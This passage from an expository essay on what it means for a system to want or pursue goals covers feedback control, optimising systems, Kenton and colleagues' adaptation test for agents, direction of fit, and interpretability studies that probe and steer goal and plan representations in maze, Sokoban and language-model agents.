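Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k, so the room approaches 20 degrees for any k between 0 and 2. If k is 2.5, the corrections are too strong, and the temperature goes from 16 to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that misses a moving light because it overshoots in this way, and they found its behavior strikingly similar to that of patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

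Corrections can also be too weak. If the room loses one degree at every step through a thin wall, the original controller takes it from 16 to 17, 17.5 and 17.75. The room settles at 18, where the controller's correction of one degree only balances the loss. To reach 20, the controller needs an extra command that it keeps from step to step and increases while the room is too cold. This command stops growing when it exactly offsets the loss, so the controller then contains a number that matches the heat loss through the wall. Control theorists call the general result the internal model principle. *Our Writings*, a web page of posts on agent foundations, gives a common statement of it, that "a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment".

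Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had abandoned the concept of purpose mainly because people believed it required a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback requires no such cause. The controller warms the room because the room is too cold now, not because it will be warm later. But this also means that the controller's output depends on the present temperature and not on where the output will lead, and the shaping condition is about the second kind of dependence.

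Feedback also seems too narrow as an account of purpose. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful, and they held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The snake's sight of the frog before the strike is just an input, and even a noise filter has inputs. The account also has trouble with a hungry mouse searching an empty grid for cheese, because a goal that does not exist sends no signals.

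### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) applies a similar idea to whole physical systems. An *optimising system* tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer running a program that finds the square root of two. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller:

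x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

From a first guess of 1, the program moves to 1.004 and eventually to 1.41421356. If someone changes the guess to 3 while it is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or go wrong if someone changed an important variable halfway through. Some first guesses don't lead to that answer, however. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, but also says that every basin of attraction has an edge. From −1 the program ends up at −1.41421356, and from 30 it moves to about −78 and then to about 1,800.

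A team of builders together with their materials is also an optimising system. If someone removes a wall, the builders put up another. Balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if some water gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

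A ball in a bowl, however, does meet the definition. It rolls to the bottom wherever we release it, and rolls back down if we push it partway up the side. Flint accepts this result and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose job was to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over, so the ball and the robot together can cope with more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone.

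It is hard to say which part of the ball-and-bowl system is the agent, because the ball moves but gravity and the shape of the bowl determine where it goes. Flint thinks we should stop looking for a part that does the optimising, since many optimising systems have no such part. If a planet orbits a star, it makes little sense to ask which of them is doing the orbiting. Similarly, a person trying to make money needs a working liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is trying to make money.

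That is a reasonable way to study optimisation, but it doesn't tell us what an agent is. The preference-based definition applies to a system with a boundary, whose outputs we can distinguish from their effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call Flint's proposal insightful but also object that it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent.

Flint does offer two properties that help. *Duality* is how far we can separate the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on. We can separate a robot from the vase it moves, but we can't do the same for a tree, which grows toward its full size without any one part directing the rest. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Flipping one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley, but no change that small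 would generally make the ball roll to a different place by itself. This resembles the earlier idea of reversing the values Stockfish gives to positions. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargeting can locate the agent, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes where it is likely to end up. Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic partly answers this doubt, though it suits digital machines much better than animals.

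### Three ways to build a self-driving car

*Feedback is central to agency*, an online essay, describes agents as devices whose behaviour depends on its consequences, and which bring the larger system around them to a target in a wide variety of environments. The essay illustrates this by comparing several ways of building a self-driving car.

If the route is fixed and the road is empty, engineers can program a car's every turn in advance. The essay calls this a *non-adaptive system*. It works only as long as the world matches the program. In traffic, the car needs sensors. It can follow rules like "if a vehicle is too close on the right, move a little to the left", which make it an *adaptive system*, like a thermostat. A more powerful method is for the car to simulate the results of many plans and follow the best one. The essay calls this a *two-level* adaptive system, because the search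 gradually improves the plan while the car's sensors correct its course on the road.

Other drivers complicate the search because they react to what the car does. The car's simulation has to predict their reactions, but those depend on the car's actions, which depend on the simulation's result. Flexible behaviour may not require a search, however. As far as anyone knows, a tree does not search through plans, yet it grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs and redirects its roots when its water source moves.

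This is a good argument that feedback matters to any system that has to reach a target in conditions its makers could not foresee. But a system can return to a target after every push without being much of an agent, as the ball in the bowl shows. The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous here, because it can describe a change in a system's output or a change in the rule that produces the output. A car that moves left when there is a van on its right has changed only its output.

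### The reversed heater

Suppose an electrician reconnects the heat pump backwards, so that every command to warm the room cools it by the same amount instead. The controller still follows the same rule.

| Step | Correct wiring | Reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 19 | 11 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 6.5 |

The reversal has in effect changed k from ½ to −½, so each step now multiplies the gap by 1.5. The controller still measures and responds to the gap, but the colder the room gets, the harder the heat pump cools it. A person who wanted a warm room would soon notice and press the other button.

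Kenton and colleagues use this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. We can call this condition the *adaptation test*. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

A contrasting example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but someone who looked only at the result might think it was there to stop the water, since no other shape would reduce the flow more. Kenton and colleagues regard their test's ability to exclude the rock as an advantage over methods that classify a system as an agent or a device only from what it actually does, because someone using those methods can mistake a lucky fit for a goal. The twitching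 robot also fails the test, since it would go on twitching whatever its twitches led to.

The test applies only if the system can find out about the change. We wouldn't deny that a firm is an agent just because it kept its old price during a shift in demand it couldn't detect. People can easily meet this condition because we can tell them about the change, but it is much less clear what it would take to inform a thermostat.

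For the test to be informative, the change also has to give the system a reason to behave differently. Suppose the heat pump loses half its power but is still wired correctly. Then k is ¼ and the room goes from 16 to 17, 17.75 and about 18.3. The controller's outputs now have different effects, but its old policy still works, so we can't tell whether it would have adapted to a more serious change.

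Planning alone does not guarantee success. If someone reversed the steering of the car that simulates its plans, but its simulation still assumed normal steering, the car would choose a plan that worked in the simulation and drive off the road. The planning car's advantage is that its information about steering is separate from its destination. An engineer could correct only the steering information, or the car could correct it from experience, and all its later plans would reflect the correction.

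### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments that would apply the test. In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares in a row and goes either left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are

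going right: 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

going left: 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.3

Let D be the mouse's choice, X its position afterwards, and U its success, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The causes in a single trial form a chain:

D → X → U

But a row of three falling dominoes forms the same kind of chain, and nothing in the diagram marks D as a decision. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which specifies how it depends on its causes. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be. A diagram that includes these mechanism variables and their effects on one another is called a *mechanised causal graph*.

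To find those effects, an experimenter changes one mechanism, gives the mouse many trials to get used to the change, and checks whether its policy is different. A mouse that always did what was best for getting cheese would behave as follows.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
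| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go to the right again. The graph therefore has an arrow from Ũ to D̃ and another from X̃ to D̃. With dominoes, moving the last one doesn't change how the first one falls, so there are no such arrows.

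These arrows run against the order of events in a trial, since where the cheese is affects the mouse's choice even though the mouse chooses before reaching the cheese. The mouse learned where the cheese tends to be from earlier trials, so this is not the backward causation that Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to avoid. The effect of the cheese's location on the choice gives the "because" in the shaping condition a meaning we can test by experiment. The mouse goes right because of where that leads if it would stop going right once going right led somewhere else.

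The same experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chances. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts to the ice to end up on the right, it must have some other reason to be there, such as a warm floor.

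Another check tests whether the policy changes for the sake of its effects. A mouse might turn left after the experimenter moves the cheese only because a strong smell from that side makes it turn its head. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the mouse in a harness so that its choice doesn't affect where it goes. A mouse that was choosing in order to get cheese then no longer has any reason to respond to the cheese's location, but a mouse that was reacting to the smell will still turn toward it.

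Kenton and colleagues combine these checks into a rule. They draw a special arrow, called *terminal*, from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ if two things are true:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter cuts off all the effects of W;
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after the experimenter cuts off all the effects of V.

V is then a decision, and W is something the decision-maker values for its own sake. In our mouse example, D is the mouse's decision and U is what the mouse values.

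They prove that this procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly under certain demanding assumptions. The agents must choose the best available policy after every possible change, settle ties consistently, and be able to learn of each change. Real mice do none of this perfectly. Separate agents also must not share a goal. If a person and a robot helper are working toward exactly the same outcome, the procedure treats them as one agent. So although it is better than Flint's definition at finding decisions, it does not always separate one agent from another.

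The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves cheese out of the graph, the procedure will classify the mouse as valuing its position for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of variables, which they treat as a frame. In this case, we can improve the frame by adding the cheese, which shows that the earlier conclusion was incomplete. Adding further variables would not make the mouse's adjustments to the cheese disappear.

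### The thermostat and its designers

Under Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a training process strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not an agent once its weights stop changing.

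Kenton and colleagues regard the need to consider how a system came about as an insight, though they admit it may seem inconvenient. Their reason is that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. A thermostat's rule, for example, suits its heater so well only because somebody designed it with heaters in mind.

But almost any useful object passes the test if we include its makers. Clockmakers would build a different clock if the day were 30 hours long, so a clock and its makers count as an agent too. Even the rock in the pipe might pass, together with a plumber who chose it to stop a leak and would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, although the rock is identical to one that rolled in by accident. This makes some sense, because the rock's fit is then no coincidence. But the plumber does all the adapting, so treating the pair as an agent teaches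 us nothing about the rock that we couldn't learn by studying the plumber.

A more serious problem is that a training process and the program it produces may be directed at different things. In CoinRun, the trainers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always on the right during training. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it. If the coin had always been on the left during training, the process would presumably have produced a program that went left, so in that respect the process was directed at the coin. Anyone who assumed the finished program had the same goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

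Sometimes, though, we need to look at how a system was created. Kenton and colleagues discuss recommendation systems, which might nudge users toward extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. In earlier joint work, Tom Everitt, one of those colleagues, had proposed removing this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers build it from records of past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the records, the model and the system's policy. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, even though a diagram of the finished system doesn't show this.

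A yes-or-no answer about the thermostat may be less useful than an account of how, and how fast, something adapts. In their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within a minute, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They also consider how effective the adaptation is, how many changes in the environment the system can handle, and how many different goals we could give it. On this view, a thermostat and its makers together adapt at the pace of product design, but the thermostat by itself does not adapt when its wiring goes wrong.

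This leaves two standards that can classify the same system differently. The controller wants a room at 20 degrees in the behavioural sense, at least to a small degree, because it steers toward that temperature despite open windows and cold nights. It fails the adaptation test because it can't adjust when its outputs start to have different effects. The shaping condition favours the adaptation test, the stricter standard, because it requires a system's outputs to be shaped by their effects. In most homes the two standards lead to the same predictions, because people rarely rewire their heating.

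### Frozen weights and learning in context

Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy will not adapt *in general*, and there are important exceptions. Freezing a network's weights means no longer adjusting the numbers that training produced. The network's outputs may still depend on a memory of what happened earlier, so its behaviour can change.

We can improve the temperature controller in this way without making it much more complicated. Suppose it stores its last command and the change in temperature that followed. If it called for warming and the room got colder, it reverses all its commands from then on. With the reversed heat pump, the temperature goes from 16 to 14, then 17, 18.5 and 19.25. The controller recovers after one mistake without anyone editing its code.

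The improved controller adapts in the sense that it acts differently *in the same present situation* after learning that its outputs have different effects. At 14 degrees it calls for cooling if it has found the wiring reversed, and for warming if it has not. Kenton and colleagues also separate the present situation from earlier learning when they let the mouse's policy for one trial depend on earlier trials. Without this separation, a policy would be a rule that takes in a system's whole history, and nothing would count as adapting. A single rule would cover the controller's behavior under both kinds of wiring. In principle, one enormous rule could also specify what the mouse would do after every possible series of experiences, and moving the cheese would not change that rule.

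A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but its input includes all the text so far, which may contain instructions, earlier attempts and their results. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a model uses this material to do something differently. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett, who distinguished creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models at the top of this scale because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn so much from human writing during training.

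Whether a frozen model can pass the test depends on what we count as one trial. If a trial is a whole conversation, nothing carries over to the next one, and the model starts each conversation with the same policy. If a trial is a single exchange within a conversation, earlier exchanges can change what the model does. For example, an engineer could let a language model run the reversed heat pump and report the temperature after every command. If the model switches from "warm" to "cool" after one or two reports, or after seeing a note about the wiring, it has adapted to a change in what its outputs do. The adaptation lasts only while that information remains in the context, but a person who forgot the wiring overnight would still have been acting for a reason the day before.

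The range of changes a system can handle matters more than whether its weights are frozen. The improved controller can handle only reversed wiring. If the electrician had connected its commands to the lights, it would keep reversing them while the room stayed cold. A network trained on thousands of rooms, half of them with reversed wiring, might have learned only to handle that same change. A better test would use effects absent from its training, such as a heat pump that responds only to every third command. Success across many such changes would be hard to explain by a stock of ready-made responses.

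Even then, we would not know which outcome the model was adapting for. It might be steering toward a warm room, or it might be producing the commands that a competent engineer would write in a text of this kind. Following the example of the mouse in a harness, we could tell the model, truthfully, that someone has unplugged the heat pump, so its commands do nothing. If it was choosing commands only for their effect on the temperature, the direction of the wiring should no longer affect its choice. If it still reverses its commands whenever we mention reversed wiring, it may be adapting for some other result of its answers, such as the user's approval, or simply following a habit from training. We could then vary how the user responds to each answer and see whether the commands change.

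## Wants as internal states

Many philosophers and AI researchers think a system wants an outcome only if it has an inner state that represents the outcome and helps to cause its outputs. A language model that reverses its commands after reading about reversed wiring may have such a state and be steering toward a warm room, or it may have a habit that produces the same commands.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called trying to get something the "primitive sign of wanting" it. But someone can want a thing without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none left and is unwilling to go shopping. If wanting depends on inner states, a system can also appear to try for something it doesn't want.

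### Direction of fit

Beliefs are also inner states that represent the world, so we need a way to tell them from wants. Sobel and Copp (2001) start from another idea of Anscombe's in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might contain exactly the same words, but if the man's purchases don't match the list, he has made a mistake in the shop, whereas if they don't match the record, the mistake is in the record.

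Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, and the world is supposed to come to match a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the corresponding standards of success: a belief is true or false, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied.

The temperature controller has a simple version of both. Its reading of 16 is like the detective's record, and its target of 20 is like the shopping list. If the room warms up to 17, only the reading changes. The difference between the two numbers makes the controller heat the room until the reading reaches the target.

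Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a definition. Roughly, a person's belief that it is dry tends to disappear when it looks to them as if it is raining, whereas a desire that it be dry tends to persist and dispose them to do something about it. Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting it as soon as the team starts losing.

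They also argue that the obvious repair is circular. The driver keeps her belief because she doesn't accept what she seems to see. But if we say that a belief disappears when the person accepts contrary evidence, we are using belief to explain belief. This is a serious objection to defining belief and desire from scratch. It matters less to functionalists, who can define perception, belief and desire together by how they interact, much as the rules of chess define "king" and "check" in terms of each other.

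The counterexamples do show that we shouldn't identify a want by its persistence alone. If the controller's sensor jams at 16, the reading stays the same whatever happens in the room, but that doesn't make it a target. A want also has to direct the system's outputs toward making the world match it.

### Ngo's six components

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that we need a *cognitive* definition of agency, meaning one about how a system thinks. He objects to purely behavioural accounts because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, and because the intentional stance works well only if we already know roughly which goals to expect. We know this for people and the things they make, but we may not for a neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers. Behavioural accounts also work poorly for systems that pursue their goals badly. Ngo thinks we have to examine the structure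 of such a system's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do.

He lists six components of goal-directed agency:

- *Self-awareness:* the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning:* it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism:* it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
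- *Scale:* its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence:* its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility:* it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each of these traits is a matter of degree. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence.

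Ngo drew up the list to describe AI systems that might seek power, and it includes more than wanting requires. A person can want a cup of tea without caring about anything distant. Consequentialism is the component closest to the two-part definition of agency because it is the only one that involves a ranking of outcomes. The others affect how much a system can act on its ranking.

### A goal and something that pursues it

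*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay that came out of work at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a simpler structure. A system is *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can separate its internals into a fairly compact goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The essay compares this with honesty. Someone is behaviourally honest if their statements are usually true, but mechanistic honesty requires caring about the truth.

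The essay leaves out far-sightedness, which Ngo includes. Many planning programs multiply the value of a result by a discount factor for every step before it occurs. With a factor of 0.5, a result ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, and with 0.99 it counts for about 90%. Raising this factor alone can make a short-sighted program far-sighted. That may make the program more dangerous, but it doesn't give it more of a goal.

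Stockfish fits the mechanistic definition, since its values for positions are separate from its search. For systems that nobody designed by hand, the essay conjectures that one which reliably achieves complicated goals in diverse environments will contain an explicit optimisation process. It also conjectures that if such a system appears to have a simple goal, it will represent that goal explicitly. The essay leaves open how much a system could achieve with a large collection of rules of thumb instead.

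It also mentions a maze-solver that might use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search and behave the same way. A reader replied that the two methods would produce the same behaviour only in the mazes we had tried. That is probably true of any maze-solver we could build, but a philosopher can stipulate one that would behave the same in every maze with either method.

### The lookup table

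In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers has written a sensible reply to everything a person could type, then to everything the person could type next, and so on, producing an enormous tree of conversations. The machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the next reply. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

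Block argues that the same method would work for a robot. Eyes and ears can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. Such a robot could behave exactly like a planner without doing any planning. It would even pass the adaptation test. If someone reversed its controls, its inputs would come to match a listed sequence that reflects the change, and the responses listed from then on would steer it correctly.

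A behavioural account has several possible answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. For example, a table for an hour's conversation has no entries for the second hour. Block points out that the programmers could make a table for any given length, but the machine would still fail in a conversation that ran longer.

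Another answer is that no such machine could exist. If a robot can distinguish only ten inputs at each step, a table for 100 steps needs 10¹⁰⁰ final branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that behaves this well must use a more compact mechanism, and good behaviour remains strong evidence of a suitable one. This answer defends the use of behaviour as evidence, but not the claim that wanting *is* a pattern of behaviour, since that claim should hold for impossible machines too.

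A behaviourist can also accept that the robot wants things. Anyone playing chess against it would be wise to assume that it wanted to win. But another of Block's examples makes this reply less attractive. Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. To each grandmaster, Jones seems to be trying hard to win. But he can only get either one win and one loss, or two draws, and the grandmasters devised the plans on both boards.

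On the internal-state view, the table robot also lacks wants. Its programmers chose each response for the outcome it would lead to, but no state in the robot represents that outcome. Like the twitching robot, it has no state we could reverse to give it the opposite aim, so we would have to rewrite the whole table.

This verdict excludes one kind of mechanism but still allows many others, including ones that don't think as we do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

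### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps the area with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching it would say that it wants to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander imagines a robot programmed to shoot blue objects. In a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector. If someone puts a lens over its camera that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimiser. It just executes its program, and any goal belonged to the people who wrote the program.

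We could reach this conclusion without reading the program, because the hologram and the lens are behavioural tests and the robot fails them. A behavioural account that requires that a goal predict what the system does in new circumstances would also rule out blue-minimising as the robot's goal, once someone had tried the right circumstances. Reading the program is quicker and shows us which circumstances to try.

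One comment on the essay describes a harder case, in which another robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and chooses its actions to leave as few blue cells as possible. It also fires at the hologram and ignores the projector, so the two robots behave identically. But the second robot has a goal and a bad model of the world. If an engineer corrected only the model, it would start shooting projectors, whereas the first robot has no such model to correct. A behaviourist who considers only inputs and outputs has to treat the robots alike, while someone who looks inside can predict how they would differ after a repair.

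In a variation on the original robot, Alexander adds a side module with human-level intelligence that can watch what the robot does but can't influence it. The module might come to believe that it is on a mission against blue, understand how holograms work, and be horrified to see itself shooting at one. An engineer who examined the module would find a clear representation of a goal, but that goal would play no part in controlling the laser.

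### Editing a maze-solving network

In trained neural networks, researchers have to look for goals among *activations*, the numbers a network computes between input and output. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

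Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. In eleven of them, high activations marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

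Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value could also redirect the network. It often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but "goal" can mean either what a system aims for or where that thing is. When someone moves the cheese, the channels change to match, so they have a belief's direction of fit. Editing them is like adding a false entry to the detective's record. The experiment shows that the network uses information about where the cheese is, which is good evidence that the cheese guides its movements. To change what the network wants, an edit would have to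 make it avoid cheese, or seek some other object, wherever that object was.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it an explicit model of the game. They say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

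The researchers looked for plans using *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before starting, the predictions became more accurate as it computed.

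They then edited the network's activations using the directions the probes had learned. In 200 levels the player could take a short or a long path, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one, and the edits were meant to make it solve the level the long way instead. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Layer edited | Player takes long path | Same, with random edits | Box takes long route | Same, with random edits |
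|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers counted an edit as a success only if the network still solved the puzzle. Successful edits therefore changed how the network reached its goal without changing the goal, which is what we would expect of a system that aims to get boxes onto targets.

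The evidence that the network compares plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it drops an obvious route that turns out to be blocked. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that a network of this design represents and uses a plan, but found no mechanism that chooses between plans by comparing their values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of what happens instead. The network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. A network can discard a bad plan this way without storing how good the result would be. The ranking of outcomes may then exist only in how the whole mechanism works, and it would be hard to identify a separate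 goal in it using the mechanistic definition.

### Maps inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar states in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid showing its own position, the walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers varied the size of the grid and the density of its walls, and ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids.

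The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked its path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

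The researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, it labelled 75.7% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal roughly where they were, but often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe had decoded. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

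This is the right kind of question because it separates what a system wants from what it believes, but the answer is less clear than the figure makes it look. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a wrong map will fit some mistakes by chance. Also, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

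Another probe was used to predict the model's upcoming moves. Just before the model answered, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all five of the next moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

Results like these show that certain information is present in the model, but not that the model wants to reach the goal square. The square was marked on the map, and a model told to avoid it would presumably encode its location just as well. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can establish even which task a network has learned.

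The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information in the form the probe reads. Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying in activations from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different position and the best move was different. Copying them at a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once could change it, but only at the words that described the grid or just before the answer, which is close to giving the model a different grid or supplying a different answer.

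### When a state governs a choice

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared edits to activations with edits to the reasoning the model writes before it moves. They could predict fairly well how decided the model was from activations near the end of the reasoning. But when they pushed those activations toward a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Completely replacing the activations of the last twelve pieces of text worked in 20.8% of cases.

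Changing the words had a much larger effect. The researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had been giving the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might work. Still, the written reasoning is a better candidate for a state that governs the choice. It is part of the agent if we count the model and its text together as the agent, as we did for the characters in Smallville. But a sentence like "the correct move is up" is a conclusion about how to reach a goal, so inserting it changes what the model does without showing what goal it was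 pursuing.

A state that ranks things as better or worse would be closer to a want. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for one by repeatedly asking models to choose which of two tasks to do and fitting a utility to each task. They trained a probe to predict the utilities from activations, and it identified a direction they call the preference vector. They required three things of it:

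- It should predict choices between new tasks. On the model Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87.
- It should change when the model's preferences change. After the instruction "you adore cheese", the scores of tasks about cheese rose roughly in line with how often the model chose them.
- Changing it should change the choice. When the researchers added the vector to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 at one extreme to about 0.99 at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

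This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the state predicts the choice, follows the preference and controls the result. However, Gilg and colleagues could not get the steering to work on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, with the methods they tried. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as general approval. They also found several unrelated directions that predict preferences, so they don't claim to have found the only one.

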